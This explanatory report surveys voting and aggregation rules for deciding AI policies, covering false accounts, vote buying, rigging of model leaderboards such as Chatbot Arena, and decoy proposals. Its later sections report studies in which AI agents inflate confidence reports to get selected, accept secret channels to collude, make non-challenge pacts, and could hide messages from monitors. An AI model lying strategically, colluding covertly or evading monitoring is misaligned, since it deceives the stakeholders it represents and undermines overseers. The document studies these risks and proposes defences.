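The designer can choose only k. Setting it to zero makes the most use of the ballots. With two options, the rule then adopts a unanimous choice and otherwise tosses a coin. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that a vote of 100 to 1 therefore ends in a coin toss.

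The nine housing voters disagree about every pair of policies, so each policy has a one-in-three chance, the same as if nobody had voted. The seven voters who don't support C all prefer both A and B to it, so C would have no chance if its two supporters didn't vote.

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) proves a lemma that shows why so little is possible. An exact copy of a ballot could come from the same voter under a false name or from a new voter with the same preferences. In the first case, adding the copy must not improve the result for that voter. In the second, it must not make the result worse for the new voter, who would otherwise do better by not voting. The ballots are identical in both cases and both voters want the same thing, so the copy cannot change the result.

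Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove this for rules that don't use chance, but with two options the argument also works for rules that use a lottery, because a voter cares only about the chance that their favourite wins. The odds must then be the same for a vote of 100 to 1 as for a vote of 1 to 1, and a rule that treats the options alike must make those odds even.

They also consider a weaker requirement that only rules out gains from casting exact copies of one's own ballot, as when someone keeps refreshing a web page and voting the same way. No rule can meet even this requirement together with participation and equal treatment of options unless it uses chance. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), the published version of Conitzer's paper, works out what changes if the rule must also be group strategyproof.

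Giving up equal treatment of options helps a little. "Keep the current policy unless every ballot prefers the new one" is false-name-proof, but a single objector can block any change. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report a related result by Fioravanti and Jordi Massó for votes on many separate items, where people's opinion of one item doesn't depend on the others. If the rule must be strategyproof and false-name-proof, and every combination of items must be possible, each item must require either one vote or a unanimous vote to pass. One person could therefore add some items to a constitution written this way and block others.

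Slightly more is possible when the options lie on a line. The five stakeholders who want to reserve 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of vacant flats have a median of 40%, but the one who wants 90% can raise it to 70% with two false accounts. A false-name-proof alternative starts from a default, say 30%, and moves only if everyone wants a higher share or everyone wants a lower one, and then only as far as the nearest reported ideal. Extra accounts cannot shift this result in their owner's favour. But these five stakeholders disagree about whether to go above or below 30%, so the result is the default, and whoever sets the default determines the outcome.

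### Making extra identities expensive

Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer suppose instead that each one costs c, on a scale where getting one's preferred option is worth 1. For two options that each have at least one vote, the most responsive false-name-proof rule gives an option that leads by m votes a winning chance of

1/2 + c × m, up to a maximum of 1.

An extra vote raises an option's chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. With c = 0.15, an option that leads by five votes to four wins 65% of the time, and one that leads by four votes always wins. Close results are rarer with more voters, so in a large electorate this rule almost always picks the option with the most support. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) extended the approach to arbitrary costs of obtaining identities.

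The protection depends on the cost of a false account relative to the stakes. If a housing policy is worth €1,000 to someone and a false account costs €1, c is 0.001. An option that leads five to four then wins 50.1% of the time, and it would need a 500-vote lead to be certain of winning. In a vote on who may compete for federal contracts, as in Frazier's proposal, almost any false account would be cheap relative to the stakes.

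People can also share the cost. With two votes on each side and c = 0.15, A's two supporters can each buy one extra vote, raising A's chance from 50% to 80%. Each gains 0.30 and pays 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also prevents this, but its outcome depends far less on the votes. If c is 0.1 and each option has between a third and two thirds of the support, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

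Organisers who can limit the share of false accounts, but not keep them all out, may require a supermajority to change the status quo. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes how Shahaf and others developed this defence. If a share s of the ballots is false, a change should need more than (1 + s)/2 of all ballots, which equals all the false ones plus half the genuine ones. False voters then cannot force through a change that most genuine voters oppose. Genuine voters can still pass a change that every false voter opposes, but only if their share, 1 − s, is greater than (1 + s)/2, which requires s to be below one third.

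With nine genuine voters and three false ones, a change needs eight of the twelve votes. If the false voters all oppose it, eight of the nine genuine voters must agree. An example in *Safe Voting* (2020) shows that too high a threshold lets a few false voters block a change. When a change needs over 90% of the votes, two false voters can block three genuine ones, and it would take 19 genuine supporters to outvote them.

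### Checking that voters are people

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a distinct living person, ideally without revealing who that person is. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposes a digital credential that an issuer gives each person only once. The holder can use it on different websites without anyone being able to link the accounts. In practice, organisers mostly rely on phone numbers, identity documents or payment details, and some projects scan people's faces or irises.

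A stronger identity check usually collects more sensitive data and turns away more genuine voters. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. In the housing vote, homeless applicants may lack documents and are likely to favour B, which puts the greatest need first. The check can therefore change the result without any fraud. If it turned away one of B's three supporters, A and B would tie at 10 Borda points each. If it turned away two, A would win by 9 to 8.

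Checking identities at registration does not show who fills in the ballot. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks that surveys use to catch bots and careless people. For seven national polls before the 2024 US election, he calculated that adding 10 to 52 such responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate was ahead. These demonstrations don't show how many respondents in real surveys are artificial. But they weaken the case for relying on a survey panel, like the one behind Collective Constitutional AI, to keep out artificial responses, because a real member can have a model answer.

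Open consultations had this problem before capable language models existed. In 2021 the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 US consultation on internet regulation were fake. Many used real people's names without their consent, so checking that the names belonged to real people would not have exposed these comments.

Another defence is to draw the voters by lot. This works well if the names come from a list that attackers cannot add to, such as a population register, but does little if anyone can join the pool. If 1,000 of 11,000 names are false, a council of 100 will have about nine false members on average. A lottery also denies most people a vote, and many of those invited decline, so the people who serve are volunteers. Drawing a small council late makes it harder to recruit colluders in advance, but once the members are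 known, an attacker can buy a majority by bribing only 51 of them.

### Rigged votes on model leaderboards

Researchers have measured false voting in most detail on Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, a public leaderboard of language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes, much as RLHF does, so its ranking has the weaknesses of the Borda count.

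An attacker first has to work out which models wrote the answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that, given suitable prompts, a simple word-counting classifier can recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy for most models. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes, moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 false votes. Casting them took about 206,000 prompts, because the chosen model rarely came up. Moving the lowest-ranked model in the test up four places took 381 votes and 24,000 prompts.

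*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to avoid this waste by voting on every pair. All the scores are linked, so a vote between two other models can still lower a rival's score. In the paper's simulations, a few hundred votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that an attacker can also succeed with the very simple strategy of voting for the chosen model when it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two shown. They tested this on a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, adding up to 10,000 false votes for each model in turn, and 21 of the models rose by more than ten places. An attacker can also vote honestly but ask only questions that suit the chosen model, such as questions in a language that its rivals handle badly. Identity checks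 do not stop this, because the voter is real and the votes are sincere.

Some rankings are so close that they are fragile even without fraud. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the top of the ranking.

All these attacks used copies of the data, and in January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the real leaderboard. By then it had bot protection, rate limits and checks for suspicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that attacking an undefended site would cost about $440, mainly for training the classifier. Rejecting repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per action to the attacker's cost, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts.

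The same paper tested whether a site can recognise attackers by their voting patterns. The site could catch attackers who voted at random on pairs that didn't include their chosen model, but not those who followed the published ranking on these pairs. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposes attackers who follow it, but also misinforms everyone else. LMArena (2025) publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can audit the leaderboard, but publishing votes can also help attackers. One of the attacks by Min and colleagues uses past votes to choose the most effective false ones.

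*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proposes publishing how many forged votes each claim can withstand. Suppose one model beats another in 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons. If 2,000 of those wins were forged, the genuine votes would be tied at 4,000 each. The certified number is somewhat smaller than 2,000, to allow for chance, and it stays valid even if attackers watch it and cast all their forged votes in a single burst. On 1.8 million real votes, the order of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. When Khosravi and Huo tested all pairs at once, they could not certify that GPT-4o was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at all.

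An attacker who alters existing votes instead of adding new ones can produce the same margin with 1,000 votes, because each alteration removes a loss and adds a win. Buying a vote has the same effect. Under plurality, C's supporters need three false accounts to win the housing vote, but only two bribes, one to a supporter of A and one to a supporter of B.

### Votes for sale

Vote buying is unusually visible in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which manage shared funds through votes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Most DAOs give one vote per token, so false accounts are useless, since 100 tokens carry 100 votes however many accounts hold them. But anyone with money can buy influence.

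In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a single transaction and used it to gain more than two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency. The attacker then passed a proposal to take the project's reserves. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, but the attacker kept less than half of that because much of the loss was in the project's own currency, which collapsed. Two months earlier, someone had gained enough votes to take over a smaller organisation, Build Finance, and removed about $470,000.

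Renting votes can be much cheaper than buying the tokens that carry them. In April 2025, a buyer paid about $10,000 through a marketplace called LobbyFi for 19.3 million votes in a committee election at Arbitrum, a blockchain network. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. The price can be so low because the holders keep their tokens and each expects their vote to make no difference. Votes in a large public vote on AI policies could be cheap to buy for the same reason, even if everyone has only one.

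Vote buyers on a blockchain can also check that the seller voted as agreed. A program can hold the money and release it once the vote appears on the ledger, so buyer and seller don't have to trust each other.

### Ballots that voters cannot prove

A voting system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to. Ordinary secrecy only prevents others from finding out without the voter's help. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced the idea of receipt-freeness in 1994. If C's supporters offer €500 for a vote in such a system, a supporter of B can take the money and vote for B anyway. The buyers know this, so they have little reason to pay.

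Receipt-freeness does not stop every bribe. C's supporters could promise each voter €500 if C wins, which requires no proof of anyone's vote. One vote rarely affects whether the money is paid in a large electorate, but it may well do so among nine people. Publishing long ballots, even without names, can also let a buyer check how someone voted. The buyer asks for a particular pattern of answers on ten unimportant statements and looks for it in the published data. With "agree", "disagree" and "pass" there are 59,049 patterns, enough to give each of the 1,002 participants in Collective Constitutional AI a different one.

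Public verification can make vote buying easier. The simplest way to let people check a count is to publish every ballot next to a code that only its voter knows. Voters can then find their own ballots and anyone can add up the totals, but voters can also use their codes to prove to a buyer how they voted.

In cryptographic voting protocols, voters post encrypted ballots on a public board. With a suitable type of encryption, anyone can combine these into an encryption of the total, and several trustees then decrypt only the total. They also publish a zero-knowledge proof that they decrypted it correctly, which reveals nothing about individual ballots. Voters may still be able to sell their votes, because encrypting a ballot uses random numbers, and a voter who knows them can show a buyer what the ballot contains. Some protocols therefore have a server re-encrypt each ballot with new random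 numbers that the voter doesn't know. The server then gives the voter a proof that the vote is unchanged, which would not convince anyone else.

Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2019, takes another approach:

1. Each eligible voter registers a key for signing votes.
2. Voters encrypt their signed votes so that only a coordinator can read them, and post them on a blockchain.
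3. A voter can replace the key at any time with another encrypted message. Votes signed with the old key no longer count after that.
4. The coordinator decrypts the messages, discards the invalid ones and publishes the total with a zero-knowledge proof that it follows from the posted messages.

A supporter of B who sells a vote can secretly change keys, sign a vote for C with the old key and show that vote to the buyer. The buyer can't tell that it won't be counted.

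The coordinator cannot falsify the total or leave out posted votes without making the proof fail. But the coordinator can read every vote, and could tell a buyer which voters kept their promises. Voters must also trust the coordinator to finish the count. A group of trustees who can decrypt only together would reduce both risks, but would make the system more complicated. MACI does not check identities, so whoever draws up the list of eligible voters has to keep false identities off it. A voter who gives a buyer full control of an account, including the only copy of the key, cannot take the vote back.

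### From the tally to the model

Even a perfect proof covers only the steps from the posted ballots to the result. In the housing vote, it could show that B won by 12 points to 11, but not that the operator trained the system on policy B or that the trained system puts applicants in greatest need first. In Collective Constitutional AI, a proof of the tally would not have covered how the researchers merged and reworded statements after the vote. Stakeholders would need to see the final text and test the system on sample applications, including pairs that differ only in whether the applicant paid the fee. The operator would also have to show that it uses the same system they tested.

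## When the voters are AI agents

Stakeholders who don't have time to read long policies or vote on many queries may have an AI agent, a program built on a language model, read the documents and vote for them. *QOC DAO* (2025) proposes a blockchain organisation whose final phase has no human voters. In that phase, software generates agents from stakeholder profiles, combines the agents' evaluations and adopts the result without human review.

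A strategyproof rule protects a vote among AI agents just as it protects a vote among people, because no voter can get a better outcome by lying about its preferences. Under other rules, the result depends on whether agents can find lies that would help them, whether they tell those lies without being instructed to, and whether they coordinate.

An agent's agreement with past human decisions is weak evidence about any of this. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) gave a single agent 3,383 proposals on which members of eight DAOs had already voted, and found that its choices agreed strongly with the members' choices. But the agent's inputs included how the lead had changed during the voting, the forum discussion, and the token's price movements in the three days before and after. An agent that copied the leading option would also have matched many of the results. Capponi and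 colleagues told the agent to choose whatever was best for the organisation's long-term growth, so it didn't represent any particular member. About 87% of the proposals were also votes for or against a single measure, and under majority rule a voter can't gain by lying in such a vote.

### Finding a profitable lie

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct test. A language model receives its own ranking of the options, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule, including how it breaks ties, and then submits a ballot. A separate program tries every ballot the model could have cast to find which would have led to a better result. The test covers plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and a version of the Copeland rule.

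Suppose an agent votes on behalf of one of A's supporters in the housing vote, which uses the Borda count. The other eight ballots give A 9 points, B 11 and C 4.

| Agent's ballot | A | B | C | Winner if ties go to A | Winner if ties go to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C (honest) | 11 | 12 | 4 | B | B |
| A, C, B | 11 | 11 | 5 | A | B |
| B, A, C | 10 | 13 | 4 | B | B |
| B, C, A | 9 | 13 | 5 | B | B |
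| C, A, B | 10 | 11 | 6 | B | B |
| C, B, A | 9 | 12 | 6 | B | B |

If ties go to A, the false ballot A, C, B helps the agent. The ballot C, A, B is a near miss, because it doesn't help the agent but a different lie would have. If ties go to B, no lie can help, so every false ballot is a pointless lie.

An agent may vote honestly because it is unwilling to lie or because it failed to work out which lie would help. Running the test twice on the same model, with one prompt asking for a sincere vote and the other for a strategic one, can help separate these explanations. If the model finds the advantageous ballot only when asked to vote strategically, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted.

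Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to run 600 elections with four models and four prompts, for a total of 9,600 answers. So far they have published only reference scores from their checking program, with no results for language models. They say that no peer-reviewed study has measured success rates on this exact task. It is therefore still unknown how often current models find advantageous lies under these five rules, although a model that can write code could try every ballot.

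### When exaggeration pays

Agents exaggerate when they have something to gain. In an experiment in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents each offered material in answer to a web query and reported how likely it was to be relevant. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A coordinator selected the two agents that reported the highest confidence.

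Zhou and colleagues recorded each agent's material and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence again under different payoffs. They did this for 200 queries, which gave 1,200 reports per payoff.

| What the agent gains from | Average change in confidence, compared with no payoff | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
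| Being selected and reporting accurately | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The accuracy score in the last row is 1 minus the squared error, which on its own rewards honesty, as in Hao and Duan's scheme. But suppose an agent believes its material has a 60% chance of being relevant and must report more than 0.65 to be among the top two. Reporting 0.66 lowers its expected score by only 0.06², or 0.0036, and the agent gets the full benefit of being selected. However heavily the coordinator weights accuracy, some agents will be close enough to the cutoff to gain from a small lie.

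One solution is to deduct from each selected agent's payoff exactly what it gains from being selected, so that it can benefit only from being accurate. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a tool that showed agents the expected payoff of every possible report without marking the best one. Only 2.1% of agents below the cutoff then crossed it, compared with 75.3% under the plain accuracy score with the same tool. A version that also deducts the loss an agent's selection causes others, as the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism does, reduced this to 0.8%. However, its selections matched those that honest reports would have produced on only 85.5% of queries, compared with 92.5% for the simpler method.

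The tool seems to have made the plain accuracy score easier to exploit, since only 51.6% of agents crossed the cutoff without it. Giving agents better ways to calculate their payoffs may make them less honest if the rule still rewards lying.

These deductions would be hard to use in a vote on AI policies. The coordinator has to know what selection is worth to each agent. In simulations, a 5% error cut the share of queries with the honest selection to 46.5% under the more elaborate method and about 15% under the simpler one. An agent acting for a stakeholder who wants policy A gains from the policy itself, and the organisers cannot measure or remove that benefit. The method also has to check some reports against the truth, so, like Hao and Duan's scheme, it does not suit disagreements about values.

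In matching, participants rank places such as schools or jobs, and a procedure assigns the places based on those rankings. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, found that language-model agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects did in comparable experiments. This held under deferred acceptance, the standard procedure for such markets, and under a more efficient variant that is not strategyproof. Top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, did not always produce more truthful reports than the variant.

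The agents' honesty therefore did not depend simply on whether the rule made lying unprofitable. Perhaps they reported truthfully out of habit, or did not see how a lie could help. Finding a useful false ranking takes more calculation than exaggerating confidence, which only requires reporting a higher number. This might explain why the agents in the two studies behaved so differently, though the tasks differed in other ways too. If so, an agent's honesty in simple tests would be poor evidence of how it will vote once someone gives it a way to calculate the best lie.

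### Secret tools and private channels

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept secret tools for colluding. Four agents played either a bluffing card game or a game in which they harvested apples and had to keep a shared river clean. The experimenters offered one agent either a private channel to a partner of its choice or secret strategy hints for the pair. The partner also had to agree. In the standard offer, the experimenters said openly that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players.

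Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. But when the offer described the same private access neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted neutrally worded offers that they refused when the access was called unfair.

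The agents were told to maximise their survival and points, so they might have accepted only because they were following that instruction. Removing it made no difference to the eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the channel every time.

Adding an ethical warning to the offer worked much better. Acceptance fell to between 0% and 16% among the larger models, although three of the four smallest models still accepted at least 55% of the time. But someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to include such a warning.

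Zeng and Rudzicz studied the effect on play only with the four smallest models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the card game, colluders with a private channel challenged other players' claims 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Of the 1,869 messages they sent, 73.7% contained a pact not to challenge each other. The secret hints told partners not to challenge each other, so only the private-channel results show agents making such pacts on their own.

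The results are weaker when agents share a goal. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, studied teams of agents with jobs such as dividing up software tasks. They gave two randomly chosen team members a private channel, without suggesting that the two use it against the others. They tested 19 models, with ten pairs of runs for each, and measured two things:

- Another language model rated the conversations for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The private channel raised the rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71.
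- The pair's advantage is how much closer its members came to their own best results than the rest of the team did. It rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment found no reliable gain.

The pair's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, but 11 or more would rise by chance about a third of the time if the channel had no effect. In a longer test with 50 pairs of runs, GPT-4.1-mini did gain a significant advantage. Nakamura and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for the large effect it had already shown.

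Even the rise in suspicious conversation may be partly harmless. In one sample message, an agent tells its partner which task it plans to take and suggests they avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the experiment could not separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

Collusion gave 15 of the 19 models a larger advantage when they were told to maximise the pair's joint reward. In a simulated hospital, coalitions were more successful if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. An agent that moderates proposals or summarises them for everyone else could have similar power in a vote.

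The housing vote mixes both kinds of situation, because A's and B's supporters compete but both groups want to avoid C. Neither experiment had agents cast ballots, so the collusion rates they measured may not carry over to a vote.

### The same model behind many ballots

Agents that run on the same model can vote alike without communicating. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, a model's decisions often barely varied between trials. The four smallest models each accepted both tools every time, in 500 trials per tool. When GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, even though the experimenters shuffled the list of partners.

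Suppose 10,000 stakeholders send agents to vote on policies A and B. 9,000 of them give clear instructions, and each is equally likely to favour either policy. The typical gap among their votes is √9,000, or about 95. The other 1,000 give instructions that don't settle the question, and their agents all run on a model that leans towards A, so all 1,000 vote for A. This gives A a lead of 1,000 votes, and A almost certainly wins. If those 1,000 stakeholders had voted by coin toss instead, the typical gap among their votes would have been only about 32. Even if only 300 agents voted for A in this way and the other 9,700 stakeholders gave clear instructions, A would still win about 99.9% of the time.

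A mixture of models helps if their leanings differ. For example, the opposite leanings of two groups of 500 agents would cancel out. But models from different developers may lean the same way. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that shared training data or similar architectures can produce patterns that look like coordination.

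Agents that run on the same model may also manipulate a vote together. In the Borda vote with ties going to B, one of A's supporters gains nothing by lying alone. But if all four supporters send agents that run on the same model, and each agent expects the other three to reach the same conclusion it does, all four may put B last, which makes A win. If the agents of B's supporters reason the same way and put A last, C wins, as it did when people lied like this.

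A rule against secret agreements would not prevent any of this, because the agents made no promises and sent no messages. A group strategyproof voting rule would stop the joint lie, but not the 1,000 agents that follow the model's leaning, since they are filling gaps in their instructions rather than misreporting them. Organisers could reduce this gap-filling by requiring agents to abstain or ask their stakeholder whenever the instructions don't settle a question.

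Shared models also give more power to whoever describes the policies. When the description changed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never accepting the private channel to always accepting it. A slightly slanted summary could shift thousands of agents' votes at once, whereas human readers would probably react in more varied ways. In a vote on a developer's own policies, many agents might run on that developer's model, which would give the developer influence over both the policies and the voters.

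### Remedies from human institutions

Governments and companies have long experience with cartels and rigged bids. Idowu and colleagues sort the methods they use against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents. Some of these have experimental support:

| Human method | Version for AI agents | Evidence from AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions | Reduce an agent's reward, restrict its tools or exclude it | Chica and colleagues (2024) simulated agents learning to set prices. Collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty rose. |
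| Leniency for those who confess | Spare the first agent to report collusion | A proposed rule for pricing agents |
| Monitoring and audits | Record messages and actions, and inspect some at random | Nakamura and colleagues significantly reduced collusion by auditing the private channel, and also by verifying agents' claims. |
| Market design | Limit communication, hide others' choices until the end, and mix different models | Keppo and colleagues (2025) found less collusion among language-model agents when there were more agents and more varied algorithms. |
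| Governance | Separate operators from overseers, introduce systems in stages, and let humans shut them down | Proposals |

None of this evidence comes from votes, and some methods would be hard to adapt. The penalty in the pricing study applied when an agent's price was above the market average. Votes have no comparable sign of wrongdoing, since similar ballots may reflect honest agreement. Idowu and colleagues also point out that sanctions work badly if a developer can replace a banned agent with a slightly modified copy.

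Leniency works only if the agents have something to confess, such as a pact made over a private channel. Copies of one model that happened to vote alike would have nothing to report. An agent might also file false reports against rivals to get a reward, so the organisers would have to check every accusation.

The evidence for monitoring is stronger, but only for messages that the organisers can see and understand. Idowu and colleagues warn that language models can hide messages in ordinary text, and that agents may learn to avoid the patterns monitors look for. Checking claims against shared records helps even if the organisers never find the coalition. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, several agents repeated a false claim that a colleague was unavailable all week, and belief in it generally grew in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. A housing operator could prevent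 such deception by letting every agent look up the applicant and vacancy data directly.

Changes to the voting procedure seem the most promising, because they don't require organisers to prove that anyone colluded. Sealed ballots stop agents from reacting to each other's votes or checking that their partners have kept a deal. Limiting the share of agents that run on any one model would reduce the effect of that model's biases. However, organisers would need to know which model each agent uses, and some stakeholders might have to accept a model they trust less.

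With only nine voters, each stakeholder can also check their agent's ballot before submitting it. This would catch an agent that misunderstood its instructions or lied against its stakeholder's wishes, but it would not stop a stakeholder who wants the agent to lie.

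## Submitting a policy in order to change the winner

Checking the ballots does not protect against an attack on the list of options. Some people propose a harmful policy because they want it adopted, while others propose a decoy, a policy that cannot win, to change which of the others wins. A decoy can work even if everyone votes honestly.

### One extra policy

Suppose a supporter of A submits A2, which is policy A with an extra clause that puts disabled applicants last. Every voter ranks it directly below A, as with the clumsy policy A′ earlier, so the Borda totals are the same. With four options, each ballot gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points:

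| Voters | Ballot | A | B | A2 | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A, A2, B, C | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | B, A, A2, C | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | C, B, A, A2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | | 20 | 17 | 11 | 6 |

A2 turns B's one-point win into a three-point win for A, and A's supporters don't have to lie as they did when they colluded.

A beats A2 on all nine ballots and B beats it on only five, so A2 adds 9 points to A and 5 to B. B's supporters can respond by submitting B2, a worse version of B, which puts B back ahead, 26 to 24. A second worse version of A then puts A ahead, 33 to 31. The result comes to depend on how many worse versions each side submits, and even C can win. With five worse versions that every voter ranks directly behind C, C gets 49 points, B 47 and A 46, although seven of the nine voters rank C and all its versions at the bottom.

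B beats A2 as well as A and C in head-to-head votes, so it still wins under any rule that elects an option that beats all the others this way. Instant runoff also picks B. It eliminates A2, which nobody ranks first, and then C, whose two votes go to B.

Under plurality, copying a policy hurts it. A would win a plurality vote with four first places to B's three. But if someone submits a reworded version of A that two of A's supporters prefer, each version gets two votes and B wins. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) describes plurality as "clone-negative" and the Borda count as "clone-positive", so an attacker has to know the voting rule to know which policy to copy.

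### Independence of clones

A group of options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether the winner comes from the group, or which outside option wins if it doesn't. Nicolaus Tideman introduced this requirement in 1987. It matters for votes on AI policies because near-duplicates are easy to introduce when people vote on drafts of a text, as Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues point out in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025).

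*Cloning in Elections* (2014) reports that single transferable vote was the only well-known rule Tideman examined that met the requirement. With a single winner, this rule is the same as instant runoff. Tideman then designed ranked pairs, which goes through the head-to-head results from the most lopsided to the closest and accepts each one unless it would complete a circle with those already accepted. The option at the top of the resulting order wins. His first version failed the requirement in a small fraction of cases, and he and Thomas Zavist corrected it in 1989. Schulze's rule, which compares chains of head-to-head wins, and Split Cycle are also independent of clones.

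Even if a rule always elects the head-to-head winner when there is one, submitting a new policy can still change the outcome when there isn't. Suppose three voters rank the policies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each policy wins one head-to-head vote, so the Copeland rule, which counts these wins, declares a three-way tie. If someone then submits a policy A2 and every voter ranks it directly below A, A and C have two wins each and B has one, so B drops out of the tie.

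Whether two policies are clones depends on how voters rank them, not on their wording. A and B are clones in the original housing vote because nobody ranks C between them. The requirement also doesn't determine which clone should win. In a twelve-voter example from Berker and colleagues, instant runoff elects one of two clones although nine voters prefer the other. That would be serious if the two were versions of a housing policy that differed in how they treat disabled applicants.

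Under a stricter requirement, composition consistency, a rule must first choose the best group of clones and then the best option within it. Berker and colleagues give an efficient way to make any rule that treats options alike meet this requirement. Their procedure finds the clones from the ballots, applies the rule to the groups, and then applies it within the winning group. With this change, even the Borda count picks B when A2 is on the ballot. But a single supporter of A can change the winner by dishonestly reporting A, B, A2, C. A and A2 are then no longer clones, so the procedure counts them separately, and A beats B by 13 points to 11.

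### Decoys that are not clones

A decoy does not have to be an exact clone. Consider two more proposals:

- Policy D is policy A, except that paying the fee counts as extra years of residence. A's and B's supporters rank it directly below A, and C's supporters rank it directly below C.
- Policy E is policy B with a permanent ban on fees. Two of B's supporters rank it just above B, the third and all of A's supporters rank it just below B, and C's supporters rank it last.

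An ethical limit on proposals might exclude A2, but probably not D or E. All the ballots behind this table are honest:

| Extra policy | Borda count | Instant runoff | Ranked pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | B | B | B |
| A2 | A | B | B |
| D | A | B | A |
| E | B | A | B |

Submitting D creates a cycle in which A beats D by seven votes to two, D beats B by six to three, and B beats A by five to four. Ranked pairs rejects the closest result, B's win over A, so A wins. Schulze's rule and Split Cycle also elect A. Submitting E changes the winner by splitting B's first-place votes, leaving B with only one. B is eliminated first, followed by C, whose supporters prefer A to E, so A beats E by six votes to three.

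Both policies are near-clones, since only two of the nine voters rank another option between D and A, or between E and B. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measured closeness by the share of such voters. He proved that with four or more options, instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule can each fail to ignore a near-clone at any share above zero, however small. With three options, these rules satisfy a weaker version of the requirement to ignore near-clones when the share is small enough.

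His data are more reassuring. In Scottish local elections, small citizen juries and figure-skating competitions, removing one of two similar options changed the winner less often when the two were closer to being clones, especially under rules that are independent of exact clones. But nobody had designed those options to exploit the voting rule, so the results may understate the danger from deliberate decoys.

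### Why changing the rule cannot stop every decoy

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, proved that no acceptable rule is safe in all cases. They studied candidates who decide whether to stand for election, but the mathematics also covers sponsors who decide whether to submit a policy. The theorem has these premises:

- There are at least three possible options.
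- The rule always picks one winner, based only on how voters rank the options on the ballot, and voters may have any rankings.
- If every voter ranks the same option first, that option wins.
- When all the possible options are on the ballot, withdrawing a losing option never changes the winner.

It follows that the rule is a dictatorship. The last premise, candidate stability, is exactly what a decoy violates.

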